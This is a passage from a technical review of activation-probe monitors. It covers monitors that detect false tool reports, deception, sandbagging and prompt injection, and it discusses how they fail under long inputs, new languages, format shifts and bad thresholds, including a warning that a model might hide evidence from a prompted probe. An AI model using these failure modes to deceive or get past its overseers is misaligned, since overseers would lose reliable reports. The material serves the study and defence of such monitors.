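Results from other tasks also depend on length. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) tested detectors of invented facts in long answers, and maximum pooling had the best average result in all six conditions. On one model, its lead over mean pooling grew from 8.1 to 12.1 AUROC points when the limit on answer length rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested texts of at most 512 tokens and found that using only the last token worked best, with an AUROC of 0.952. Taking the maximum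 lowered this by 0.067, and averaging over all tokens lowered it by 0.099. In a short text, the last token's representation may already contain the relevant information from the whole text.

For the tool-report monitor, the engineers could score each report separately, so that a report in a six-hour run looks more like one in a short chat. False alarms would still accumulate over a long run. If a run contains 300 accurate reports and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. Keeping that chance to 1% per run would require a false-alarm rate of about one in 30,000 per report. The method also works only if the activations at a report such as "All twelve tests passed" already reflect a log the assistant received an hour earlier.

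### Giving a probe more or less freedom

*Telling FIBS* (2026), which tests probes that detect sabotage and deception, distinguishes two ways to enlarge a linear probe. Engineers can add capacity in the form of more parameters, which lets the probe fit patterns that a linear one can't, or they can widen its input span to include more tokens or layers.

It is still unclear whether giving a monitor more capacity helps. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) compared probes on held-out data. Linear probes on a single layer had a mean AUROC of 0.964, and adding the two neighbouring layers lowered it to 0.956. The most elaborate single-layer probes averaged 0.897 and varied much more, from 0.810 to 0.955. All the probes used the same learning rate and number of training passes, which may have been a poor choice for the larger ones.

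The Gemini study has the opposite bias, because Kramár and colleagues tuned their training for probes at least ten times larger than a linear one. On public datasets, their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, while ordinary logistic regression reached at least 0.94. Poor training can't explain why the linear probe missed 99% of long attacks, since the same probe caught 86% of short ones. But poor training may have made linear probes look worse than they should in the other comparisons.

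Papers also disagree on which activations to use. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports that the outputs of a model's attention and feed-forward blocks beat the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer, by 7% to 12% on a logarithmic version of AUROC. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* found that the same choice changed AUROC by no more than 0.004. Engineers will have to test both options on their own monitor.

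Restricting a probe may improve its performance in a new regime more than enlarging it would. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained linear probes on role-playing scenarios in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was either honest or deceptive. They then tested the probes on other kinds of deception, including sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and reports that concealed insider trading.

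The analysis started from the principal components of the training activations, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. A probe trained on the test data and using only the top 100 components separated honest from deceptive answers with AUROCs between 0.87 and 0.95. These components therefore contained the necessary information, but the probe trained on role-play had put its weight on the wrong directions.

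Yoo and Skapars next searched for components that would transfer to the test domain. Starting with none, they repeatedly added the component that most improved performance on labelled test-domain examples, while fitting the weights only on role-play data. With 8 to 15 components, the probe came close to the performance of one trained on the test domain. Because the search needs test-domain labels, it gives an upper bound on performance rather than a usable method.

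To choose components without such labels, they gave a language model the eight training examples that scored highest on each component and the eight that scored lowest. The model described how the two groups differed and rated from 1 to 10 how well that difference should generalise. No component was rated above 6, so they kept the 19 that were rated 6 in each of two runs.

| Test data | All activations | 19 components chosen from descriptions | Components chosen with test-domain labels |
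|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The descriptions recovered 78% of the possible improvement on insider trading but only 25% on sandbagging, the less familiar task. A third test was uninformative because the unrestricted probe already reached 0.874. Choosing the components the original probe relied on most was no better than using all of them. This is consistent with the earlier calculation about shortcuts, in which the most conspicuous feature gets most of the weight. The evidence comes from one model, one layer and one training set, so the company should try the method on labelled Korean chats and unattended runs before relying on it.

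### Asking the model a question first

Another approach is to change the model's input before probing its activations. Henk Tillman and Dan Mossing of OpenAI tested this approach, which they call prompted probing, in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*. They add a yes-or-no question after the passage, such as whether it contains violence. A linear probe then uses the activations at the last token, just before the model would answer.

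Tillman and Mossing suggest that the question makes the model gather the relevant information in one place. If so, the probe no longer has to find a false claim somewhere in 300,000 tokens, although the model still has to. For the tool-report monitor, the question could be whether the assistant's last report matches the tool log.

The experiments used a version of GPT-4o and four tasks, which were detecting harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. Prompted probes beat ordinary last-token probes most clearly when there were few labels. For harassment and violence, the experiments also tested transfer from English passages to other languages, and between single messages and conversations. In all four cases, prompted probes transferred better than, or about as well as, ordinary probes that did equally well on familiar data. The advantage was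 clearer across languages than across conversation types.

A competing method used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations as a long list of features, most of them zero, and took each feature's maximum over all tokens. Under shift, it did worse than the ordinary probe in two of the four cases.

Prompted probing takes more compute than a plain probe because the model has to process a reformatted copy of the conversation. Placing the question at the end lets several monitors share most of that computation. Tillman and Mossing warn that a model trained in ways that reward deception might recognise the question and hide the evidence, a risk that a plain probe avoids. Their comparison leaves out fine-tuned guard models, though they mention that, in their experience, a much smaller guard model trained on more data matched or slightly beat their best methods on harassment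 and violence.

In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) of Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, examined which part of the added text matters. They placed short instructions of similar length after the user's message. One asked the model to classify the input as malicious or benign, and another asked it to classify the input as A or B without saying what the letters meant. Others told the model to read carefully or stated an irrelevant fact about the ocean. The probe used the activations at the end of the instruction, and the system then removed the instruction so that it couldn't affect the reply. This avoids processing the conversation twice.

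For each of nine datasets containing attacks, they trained on all the other datasets and tested on that one. They did this with three open models. The table shows changes in percentage points compared with no added text.

| Added instruction | Llama: AUROC | Llama: recall at 1% false alarms | Qwen: AUROC | Qwen: recall | Gemma: AUROC | Gemma: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read carefully | −0.4 | −9.1 | +0.8 | +4.7 | +0.6 | +17.3 |
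| Classify as A or B | +3.6 | −8.4 | +1.2 | +4.2 | +2.7 | +17.6 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +19.6 | +0.6 | +4.5 | +3.2 | +24.2 |

Instructions with meaningless A/B labels improved AUROC about as much as instructions that named the real classes, by up to roughly 4 points. But at a strict threshold, naming the real classes made a large difference on Llama and a smaller one on Gemma. A team that looked only at AUROC could choose the A/B instruction for Llama and catch fewer attacks than with no instruction. David and Fomin warn that recall at this threshold varies a lot, so the direction of the difference is more trustworthy than its size.

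It is unclear why asking for a meaningless classification helps. On Gemma without added text, the directions separating attacks from harmless prompts were almost unrelated across datasets, with an average cosine similarity of 0.18. Adding a classification instruction raised the similarity to 0.90. But almost any added text made the directions carry over better between datasets on Gemma, so their greater similarity can't fully explain why asking for a classification helps.

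Added text also helped probes that combine many tokens, in 110 of 120 combinations of model, layer, probe and instruction. The gains were largest where the original probe was weakest. All the tests used single-turn chat inputs, without tool logs or long agent runs, so the tool-report monitor would be a new case for this method too.

### Passing uncertain cases to a larger model

A cascade runs a cheap monitor first and uses a more expensive one only for cases the first cannot settle. In the version that Kramár and colleagues tested, a probe clears prompts that score below a lower threshold and flags those above an upper one, and a prompted Gemini model decides the rest. With the rolling-window probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade had a lower error than either monitor alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every prompt. The paper gives the share of prompts passed to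 Gemini as 8% in some places and 3% in others. The gain in accuracy is less certain than the cost saving, because the uncertainty ranges mostly overlap and the team picked the best thresholds from test results.

The larger model receives only what the probe passes on, which is a serious weakness in an unfamiliar regime. As the distance example showed, a linear probe can become more confident as its inputs get further from its training data. If it confidently clears every false report in long Korean runs, even a perfect second stage won't catch any of them.

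Dilution creates a different problem, because it makes the cascade either review all long prompts or miss the attacks in them. In the earlier example, an attack in 100,000 tokens and a harmless prompt of the same length both have average scores close to −0.05. If the cascade defers scores between −0.1 and 0.1, it sends both to the larger model, along with every other long prompt. If it defers only scores between −0.03 and 0.03, it clears both. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) recommends setting the deferral band's width separately for each domain, because widening the band reduces misses but adds cases to review.

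Some cascades instead send every alarm from the first stage to a second, and act only if the second also flags the case. *Agentic Security* (2026) gives an example in which 5% of cases are bad. The first stage catches 90% of bad cases and wrongly flags 30% of good ones, while the second catches 85% and wrongly flags 10%. If their errors are independent, the combined system catches 0.9 × 0.85 = 76.5% of bad cases and wrongly flags 0.3 × 0.1 = 3% of good ones. Compared with the first stage alone, the share of alarms that are correct rises from 14% to 57%, but the share of bad cases caught falls from 90% to 76.5%.

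It is hard to find two stages that fail independently. The same paper warns that stages from one model family tend to fail on the same inputs, and in the Gemini cascade the probe uses Flash's activations while the second stage is Flash itself. Larger models can also fail on long inputs. When prompted directly, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed 55% of the long attacks, far more than the rolling-window probe. Engineers therefore have to check separately that the second stage works in the new regime.

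In the two-stage system described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the final verdict on an exchange that reaches the second stage depends on the average of both stages' scores. Used alone, the best linear probe, which used activations from every layer, did almost as well against attacks as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 when Anthropic set both to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chats.

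### Modelling how the system moves

Monitors for robots and vehicles can use knowledge of how the system changes over time. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) considers an aircraft approaching a runway that ground vehicles may cross. The monitor receives noisy observations of the vehicles and must estimate the risk of a collision within a set number of steps.

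Skurka and colleagues learn a hidden Markov model instead of training a classifier to predict collisions directly from past observations. The model consists of possible states, the probabilities of moving between them, and the observations each state can produce. The states are called hidden because the monitor has to infer them from the observations. In their version, each probability of moving between states is a range, and the monitor reports the highest risk consistent with those ranges.

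The ranges depend on the amount of data. Suppose the chance that a waiting vehicle enters the runway at the next step starts with a range of 0.01 to 0.99, and the engineers count this starting range as worth ten observations. If the vehicle enters in 10 of 100 observed cases, the new limits are

(10 × 0.01 + 10) / 110 = 0.09 and (10 × 0.99 + 10) / 110 = 0.18

If the engineers have seen only ten cases, with one entry, the same formula gives 0.06 and 0.55. The observed rate is 10% in both situations, but the monitor's upper limit on the risk is 18% in the familiar one and 55% in the rare one. A classifier trained on the same data may not adjust for the smaller number of cases.

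Skurka and colleagues prove that if the list of states is right and the true probabilities lie within the ranges, the monitor's risk estimate is never below that of an ideal monitor with the same observations. They also direct new simulations towards situations where the estimate is still vague. In their tests, the learned model generally missed fewer dangerous cases than the ideal monitor at the same threshold and raised only moderately more false alarms. Two monitors trained directly on data were much less accurate, although one of them was designed for systems without randomness.

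The guarantee depends on the list of states. When some variables were withheld from a snakes-and-ladders game, the monitor sometimes underestimated the risk. Results were poor on the two largest airport models, which have about 11,000 and 22,000 states. The run on one did not finish within 12 hours, and every method's estimates on the other were far from the ideal. The monitor is also slower than a simple regression. On one test with two robots, it took 20 milliseconds per estimate, while the regression took 0.003.

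The company could use this approach for parts of its assistant with only a few states, such as an email, which is unwritten, saved as a draft or sent. Nobody can list everything a language model might do in six hours, so the company still needs a learned classifier for the rest.

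## Testing on situations left out of training

Engineers need to know how the tool-report monitor will do in regimes that its training data doesn't contain, and the usual test, a random split, doesn't measure this. They shuffle all their labelled chats, train on perhaps 80% of them and test on the other 20%, so chats from every regime, customer and template land in both sets. If 100 chats share a template, about 80 go into training and 20 into the test, and the monitor can do well on those 20 by recognising the template.

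The difference can be large even within one dataset. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, trained probes to detect harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, which has about 87,000 training examples and a separate test set of 1,700. They held back a random fifth of the training examples to choose settings. A linear probe on Gemma 3 27B had an F1 score of 97.8% on that fifth and 88.0% on the test set (F1 combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are correct).

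### Leaving one dataset out

Leave-one-dataset-out testing splits the data by source instead. Suppose the company has by now labelled five regimes: short English chats, long English chats, English chats with customers' own tools, unattended English runs and short Korean chats. The engineers then work as follows:

1. Set aside every chat from one regime, say the Korean one.
2. Train the monitor on the other four, without using the Korean chats for any decision.
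3. Score the Korean chats, and record the AUROC and the recall at the chosen false positive rate.
4. Repeat until each regime has had its turn.

This produces five monitors and five sets of results. The company deploys none of these monitors, because it trains the final one on all five regimes. The results estimate how well a monitor built this way would perform on a sixth regime.

Reporting the five results separately is safer than pooling the scores. Suppose a monitor gives a false report 0.9 and an accurate one 0.6 in one held-out regime, and 0.5 and 0.2 in another. The AUROC is 1 in each regime. When the scores are pooled, the false report at 0.5 ranks below the accurate one at 0.6, so only three of the four pairs of false and accurate reports are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75. A low pooled AUROC can therefore mean that the monitor ranks reports poorly within regimes, or just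 that its scores run higher in one regime than in another.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applied the method to linear probes that detect malicious prompts, using 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts. With Llama-3.1-8B, random splits gave an AUROC of 0.996, while leaving out one dataset at a time gave 0.912, pooled over all the held-out prompts. Across the four main models, the gap between these two AUROCs ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Pooling may account for some of the gap, but accuracy also fell. On the six datasets with official test sets, it was 1.2 to 25.4 points lower when the probe's training data excluded the dataset being tested.

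Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so a probe can label those prompts correctly just by recognising which dataset they came from. Fomin trained a classifier to identify the source dataset, and it was right 96.6% of the time. The gap was still 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both classes, so one-sided datasets aren't the only cause.

Fomin also used the repeated training to look for shortcuts. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the probe trained on everything, 1.9 when dataset A is missing and 0.2 when dataset B is missing. Dividing the smallest weight by the weight in the full probe gives 0.1, and a value far below 1 means the feature's usefulness depends on one dataset. By this measure, between 28% and 44% of the top features were shortcuts. The measure may overcount shortcuts, because if B is the only dataset with attacks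 hidden in emails, a feature that really detects those attacks would also lose its weight without B. Common remedies, such as reweighting the examples or removing the directions that identify datasets, did not close the gap.

### The full transfer matrix

Leaving one regime out of training shows whether the monitor has trouble with that regime, but not which of the other four helped. To find out, the engineers can train a monitor on each regime alone and test it on all five. The 25 results form a transfer matrix, with a row for each training regime and a column for each test regime. On the diagonal, where the training and test regimes are the same, the engineers still need to split the data randomly into training and test sets.

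Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, built such matrices for three kinds of deception. In one dataset, a system prompt told the model to answer factual questions falsely. In another, the model played a character who deceives. In the third, its answer contradicted what it appeared to believe. These are the AUROCs for Gemma 3 27B:

| Training data | Tested on instructed falsehoods | Tested on role-play | Tested on contradicted beliefs |
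|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed falsehoods | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Anyone who used just one of these datasets and split it at random would have reported a perfect monitor. Transfer was also asymmetric, since training on role-play data helped to detect instructed falsehoods, while training on instructed falsehoods gave a result slightly below chance on role-play. In the last column, both transferred probes mostly ranked honest answers above deceptive ones. A shortcut can produce this kind of reversal, as the error-message example showed.

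Each probe used the layer that had worked best on its own training data, which might have hurt its performance on other data. Kumar retrained the probes at the layer that suited the test data and found no improvement on average. That check is hard to rely on, because its average for this model before the layer change is 0.602, whereas the six transfer results in the matrix average 0.418.

A matrix is a harsher test than leaving one regime out, because each monitor learns from a single regime. Monitors trained separately on two regimes may both fail on a third, while a monitor trained on both regimes together may work there if the two have different shortcuts and only the real property predicts the label in both.

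### Choosing the held-out regimes and keeping them clean

Two datasets can come from nearly the same operating regime, and leaving one out is then a weak test of how the monitor handles a new regime. Fomin merged two collections that had identical system prompts about protecting a password, so that the probe was never trained on one and tested on the other. The engineers should likewise keep together all chats that share a template or an underlying task, and keep translated chats with their originals.

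The other regimes in the training data determine what a held-out result measures. If the company holds out short Korean chats but trains on long Korean runs, the test mostly measures how the monitor handles a change in length. To test a change in language, the company has to hold out all Korean data. Each held-out regime also needs both false and accurate reports, because AUROC requires both classes. The engineers should choose the held-out regimes and define a pass before training. Otherwise, they may be tempted to dismiss the regime with the worst result as unrepresentative.

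The easiest way to spoil the test is to tune the monitor on the held-out data. Suppose engineers compare 20 equally good settings, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The setting that scores best will look, on average, about 5.6 points better than it is. This matters for probes because the best setting varies from one dataset to another. When Fomin held out HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, a probe at the last token of the prompt template was right 65% of the time, and one at the last token of the user's message was right 43% of the time. On a dataset of attacks sent by email, the same two positions gave 29% and 71%. Someone who chose the position after seeing each result could report 65% and 71%, although no single probe achieved both.

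The remedy is to choose settings in a second loop inside the first. With the Korean chats set aside, the engineers leave out each of the remaining four regimes in turn, try every setting, and keep the one with the best average score. They retrain on all four regimes with that setting, then score the Korean chats. With ten settings, this takes 4 × 10 + 1 = 41 monitors for each held-out regime, or 205 in total. That is practical for linear probes once the activations are stored, but probably not for guard models. A company that can't train that many monitors can choose settings on three of the five regimes and keep the other two for the final test.

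### Probes that carried over

The best-known success is a probe that detects conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*) trained it on Llama-3.3-70B's activations for about 8,000 texts that GPT-4o wrote.

The researchers built these texts in three steps. GPT-4o first wrote pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, varying the subject, the people involved and the type of harm from pair to pair. In one pair about schools and the environment, a class discovers that a chemical plant is polluting the sea, and another class loses interest in its compost bin. GPT-4o then wrote a message for each situation, in English, Hindi, German or French, in one of four tones and at lengths from about 20 to 200 words. Finally, it rated how high the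 stakes were from 1 to 10, and the researchers dropped messages with a middling score or low confidence. They also removed messages dominated by telltale words such as "minor". Even after this filtering, a classifier that only counted words labeled 88.9% of the training data correctly.

The six test sets came from elsewhere and differed from the training texts in several ways:

| Test set | Content | Average length in tokens | Difference in word frequencies |
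|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic test split, for comparison | Messages written by GPT-4o | 99 | 0.02 |
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Conversations with an assistant | 276 | 1.77 |
| MT Samples | Doctors' reports | 785 | 1.76 |
| MTS Dialog | Talks between doctors and patients | 328 | 2.50 |
| ToolACE | Tool use (synthetic) | 804 | 2.11 |
| Mental Health | Social media posts | 170 | 1.81 |
| Aya Redteaming | Prompts meant to draw out harmful replies | 23 | 0.82 |

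The last column gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two collections use words equally often.

The probe's mean AUROC was above 0.99 on synthetic test data and 0.916 on the six outside sets. The word-counting classifier did much worse on the outside sets, so the probe must have learned more than vocabulary. But at a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model the researchers tried. The researchers concluded that neither could be used alone where false alarms directly affect users, and recommended the probe as a first filter.

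Several choices make this test easier than live use. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so any quirks of its judgement that the probe has learned count in the probe's favour. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o on 87% of a sample and with one another on 78%, which suggests its labels are reasonable for a vague concept. McKenzie and colleagues also removed ambiguous cases from the test sets, and live traffic will contain many of them. They used parts of four sets during development, leaving only Mental Health and Aya Redteaming untouched. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.90 on Aya. On Mental Health it did worse than nearly all the language models it was compared with, and the researchers don't know why.

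Oldfield and colleagues had more mixed success. They tested the probes trained on WildGuardMix on three other datasets, keeping the threshold at 0.5. The results below are for the linear probe on Gemma 3 27B.

| Test set | Share of harmful prompts | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 100% | 99% | – | – |
| ToxicChat | 7% | 79% | 13% | 33% |
| OpenAI-Moderation | 31% | 85% | 33% | 54% |

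They attribute the low precision mainly to different rules about what counts as harmful. Their more elaborate probes flagged a request for "an interesting love story where the girl dies" and another for bikini wallpapers, both of which are labeled harmless in ToxicChat. The researchers consider these alarms reasonable, though that is harder to defend for the wallpaper request.

On ToxicChat, precision is low largely because harmful prompts are rare. Out of 1,000 prompts, 70 are harmful. The probe catches 55 of these but also flags about 117 of the 930 harmless prompts, so about 32% of its alarms are correct. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of 86%. The result on the third dataset is more worrying, because the probe flagged a third of the harmless texts.

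### Probes that did not

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained classifiers on activations to separate malicious prompts from ordinary instructions. Each training set combined harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset with one of two collections of harmful questions. Accuracy was at least 98.8% on held-out prompts from the same sources. It was between 0% and 30.5% on harmful requests from HarmBench, depending on the model and the training data, and between 79% and 95% on harmless instructions from another dataset, Dolly.

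Each of these test sets contains only one class, so the paper gives no AUROC. Its published figures are still evidence that the problem was in the ranking and not only in the threshold. In nine of the 14 combinations of model and training data, the classifier flagged a smaller share of the harmful requests in HarmBench than of the harmless ones in Dolly. If it had still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones, it would have flagged a larger share of HarmBench.

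Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request and keep the wording around it, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers still labeled 63–92% of these harmless requests malicious. When GPT-4o rephrased a selection of them, accuracy rose from 21–37% to 83–100%. The classifiers had apparently learned how people phrase requests in the harmful datasets. They were also sensitive to single words, flagging 40–80% of harmless questions like "How to kill a Python process".

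The evidence on deception is split. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported in 2025 that linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct separated honest from deceptive responses with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on several datasets. In August 2026, an independent researcher reproduced all nine published values from the scores Apollo had released. The researcher then trained new probes on five smaller models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and tested them on three of Apollo's datasets (role-play, insider trading and sandbagging).

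Within a dataset, the small models' mean AUROCs were between 0.88 and 0.91. Across datasets, the mean AUROC of 30 tests was 0.468. Only 11 of the 30 results were below 0.5, but some were far below it. Probes trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging scored between 0.157 and 0.273 on all five models, with standard errors of at most 0.016. Reversing these probes' outputs would raise the AUROC to between about 0.73 and 0.84, but nobody would know to reverse them without labelled sandbagging examples.

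These results don't refute Apollo's. The replication didn't test the 70-billion-parameter model, which had written all the responses. A small model processing a lie written by another model may have no internal state corresponding to an intention to deceive, so the probes may have had little to detect beyond the text. The datasets were also small. The validation set for the role-play data had only about 17 honest dialogues, and the AUROC from a single random split ranged from 0.88 to 0.97 depending on the seed. The researcher switched to averaging over five splits.

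### Why the results disagree

Differences between the properties being detected may explain some of the variation in results, but not all of it. It is usually plain whether a message is about chemical pollution or compost, while deception depends on how a statement relates to what the model believes. Yet results for harmful requests alone vary as widely as results for different properties. Wang and colleagues and Oldfield and colleagues both tested linear classifiers on Gemma 3 27B with HarmBench. Wang and colleagues' classifiers caught 0% or 16.5% of the requests, depending on the training data, while Oldfield and colleagues' caught 99%. The property, the monitored model and the source of the test requests were the same, so none of these can explain the difference.

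Broader training data probably explains much of the difference, since WildGuardMix is large and contains many disguised attacks. But the two teams also used different activations. The less successful classifiers used the last token at the last layer, while the more successful one averaged over all tokens at layer 40 of 62. Training on many datasets doesn't guarantee success either. Fomin trained on all the other datasets and still got 43% or 65% on HarmBench, though with a smaller model.

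Kumar's study has a similar complication. Kumar tested the 27B probe on answers in eight styles, such as pirate talk and sarcasm, and the mean AUROC fell to 0.485. After Kumar added four of the styles to the training data, the mean on the other four was 0.983. Kumar concludes that narrow training data caused the whole collapse. However, the second experiment also used a different layer, where a probe trained only on plain answers already averaged 0.921 on the same four held-out styles. The change of layer therefore accounts for most of the recovery, and the added styles account for the rise from 0.921 to 0.983.

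Results did not consistently improve with model size. The high-stakes probe reached 0.887 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama and 0.916 on the 70-billion-parameter one. With one of the two training sets, Wang and colleagues' classifiers caught 7.5% of HarmBench on the smaller of these models and 0.5% on the larger. In Kumar's matrices, the average transfer result was 0.53, 0.55, 0.58 and 0.42 for models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Results also differed on the same model. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Yoo and Skapars measured 0.606 from role-play to sandbagging, while the August replication measured 0.157. Small decisions about layers, tokens and responses may move a result from above chance to below it.

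Format is a likely cause of the sandbagging reversal, because the role-play data consists of free conversation and the sandbagging data consists of multiple-choice answers. Within the sandbagging data, even the 1-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of at least 0.99, which is suspiciously high for a subtle property.

Using the same labeller for training and test data raises the score, as in the high-stakes study, and using different labelling rules for the two lowers it. Labels can also be wrong in ways that scores within a dataset can't reveal. Between 29% and 41% of the "deceptive" answers to Kumar's factual questions were correct, because the model had failed to lie as instructed. The probe scored those answers as highly as the real falsehoods, so it was apparently detecting the instruction to deceive.

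Most of these studies changed several things at once. To separate the explanations, someone has to change one and hold the rest still:

| Suspected cause | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The question that the labels answer | Texts, model, layer |
| Format | The layout of the test texts | Their meaning and labels |
| Model size | The model, within one family | Datasets, relative layer, method |
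| Breadth of training data | The number of training regimes | The total number of labels |
| Labels | The labelling rule for the test set | Test texts and monitor |

Wiryadi (2026) made a comparison of this kind in a five-week course project, translating the high-stakes test sets into Indonesian, a language absent from the probe's training data. The mean AUROC fell from 0.905 to 0.896 on Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.897 to 0.887 on Gemma 3 12B. The drop from synthetic to outside data had been larger, between 6% and 13%. The small drop under translation is encouraging for the company's Korean chats, although a translated English message may differ from what an Indonesian speaker would write.

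To test whether breadth helps, the engineers could train one monitor on 1,000 short English chats and another on 250 chats from each of four regimes, then test both on the fifth regime. If the second monitor does better, they should label chats from new regimes next. If both do equally badly, they should try different layers and check the labels before collecting more data.

### What a handful of regimes can prove

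Suppose the monitor passes in every held-out regime. If a share p of all regimes would fail the test, the chance that k regimes drawn at random all pass is (1 − p)^k. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of this happening is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

and this is the 95% upper bound on the share of regimes that would fail. For k = 5, the fifth root of 0.05 is 0.55, so the bound is 45%.

| Regimes tested, all passed | Upper bound on the share that would fail |
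|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 13 | 21% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

Five passes out of five are therefore compatible with failure in almost half of all regimes. The number of chats within each regime doesn't affect this bound. If one regime in 13 fails, the upper bound rises from 21% to 32%. The company's list has only 60 regimes, which tightens the bounds slightly. Up to 26 of the 60 could still fail after five passes, and up to 11 after 13 passes.

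The formula assumes that a monitor that passes the test in a regime is reliable there, but it can also pass by luck. Suppose a pass means catching at least 16 of 20 false reports. A monitor whose true recall in a regime is only 70% will pass about 24% of the time. If its recall is 70% in every bad regime, the test exposes only 76% of them, and the bound for 13 passes rises from 21% to 27%.

The random draw is the harder condition to meet. Researchers usually test on existing datasets, which tend to cover regimes where labels are easy to get. McKenzie and colleagues picked their six datasets to represent realistic uses, so even six clear passes wouldn't justify the 39% figure. Public datasets also share prompts and templates, so 13 of them provide less evidence than 13 independent draws would. The company chose its five regimes by traffic and expected harm. That was sensible for training,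 but it leaves the bound unjustified, and the bound could be too high or too low.

The company can meet the condition for the regimes it has listed by drawing 13 at random from the 55 it has not yet used for training or tuning, and labeling a test set for each, even when the language or tools make this difficult. To bound the share of traffic in failing regimes instead of the number of failing regimes, it can draw live conversations at random and test the regime each one belongs to. Rare regimes such as unattended runs, at 2% of traffic, will seldom be drawn this way, so they need their own tests. Neither method covers tools that customers connect later, or attackers who search for a regime where the monitor fails.

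## Setting an alarm threshold

Even if a monitor ranks false reports above accurate ones in a new regime, it needs a threshold suited to that regime. The company chose its threshold using short English chats. With the same threshold in another regime, the monitor could raise an alarm on nearly every chat or on none.

### When the ranking holds and the threshold fails

The first row below repeats the ten scores used earlier to explain AUROC, with the threshold at 0.55. Every score is 0.5 higher in the row for Korean chats and 0.5 lower in the row for unattended runs.

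| Regime | False reports | Accurate reports | AUROC | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short English chats | 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60, 0.30 | 0.80, 0.50, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.80 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Short Korean chats | 1.45, 1.40, 1.20, 1.10, 0.80 | 1.30, 1.00, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.80 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Unattended runs | 0.45, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, −0.20 | 0.30, 0.00, −0.10, −0.30, −0.40 | 0.80 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

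AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays at 0.80. A linear probe's scores shift in this way if the activations in a new regime all differ from the old ones by the same vector v, because every score then changes by w·v. With the earlier weights w = (0.5, 1, 2) and v = (0, 0.1, 0.2), the change is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5.

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* reports a test of this on 20 areas of regulation. For every pair of areas, researchers fitted a probe and set a threshold for a 5% false positive rate on one area, then applied both to the other. The mean AUROC barely fell, from 0.952 to 0.943. The median false positive rate was 7%, but the 95th percentile was between 26% and 31%.

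Real traffic can cause the same problem. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreak detectors on four open chat models. They set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and then measured false alarms on 500 prompts from real chatbot users. A linear probe wrongly flagged 12% to 20% of the real prompts, depending on the model. MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with stored examples, wrongly flagged 12% to 27%. Calibrating MTK on an equally small set of real prompts gave a lower false positive rate, so the size of the Dolly set doesn't explain the extra false alarms. A more likely cause is that both detectors had learned from other Dolly prompts, which made the calibration prompts score unusually low and so lowered the thresholds.

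Recalibrating on real prompts brought MTK's false positive rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but on Llama-2 the share of attacks it caught fell from 97% to 57%. MTK still missed nearly all of some attacks with high AUROCs. On Llama-3, it caught only 0.2% of one family, despite an AUROC of 0.918. On Llama-2, the same family scored just below the threshold, so letting the false positive rate rise from 5.4% to 7.6% raised the share caught from 11% to 100%. These were all published attacks, and an attacker who knew about the detector might evade it more often.

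If a monitor has become worse at ranking cases, changing the threshold can't fix the ranking. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) reports that probes with AUROCs of at least 0.996 on a broad test fell to between 0.701 and 0.860 on closely matched harmful and harmless cases. Between 48 and 69 of the 70 harmless cases scored above the old threshold. New thresholds chosen from matched, labelled pairs still gave error rates of 23% to 33%.

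### How many safe cases a threshold needs

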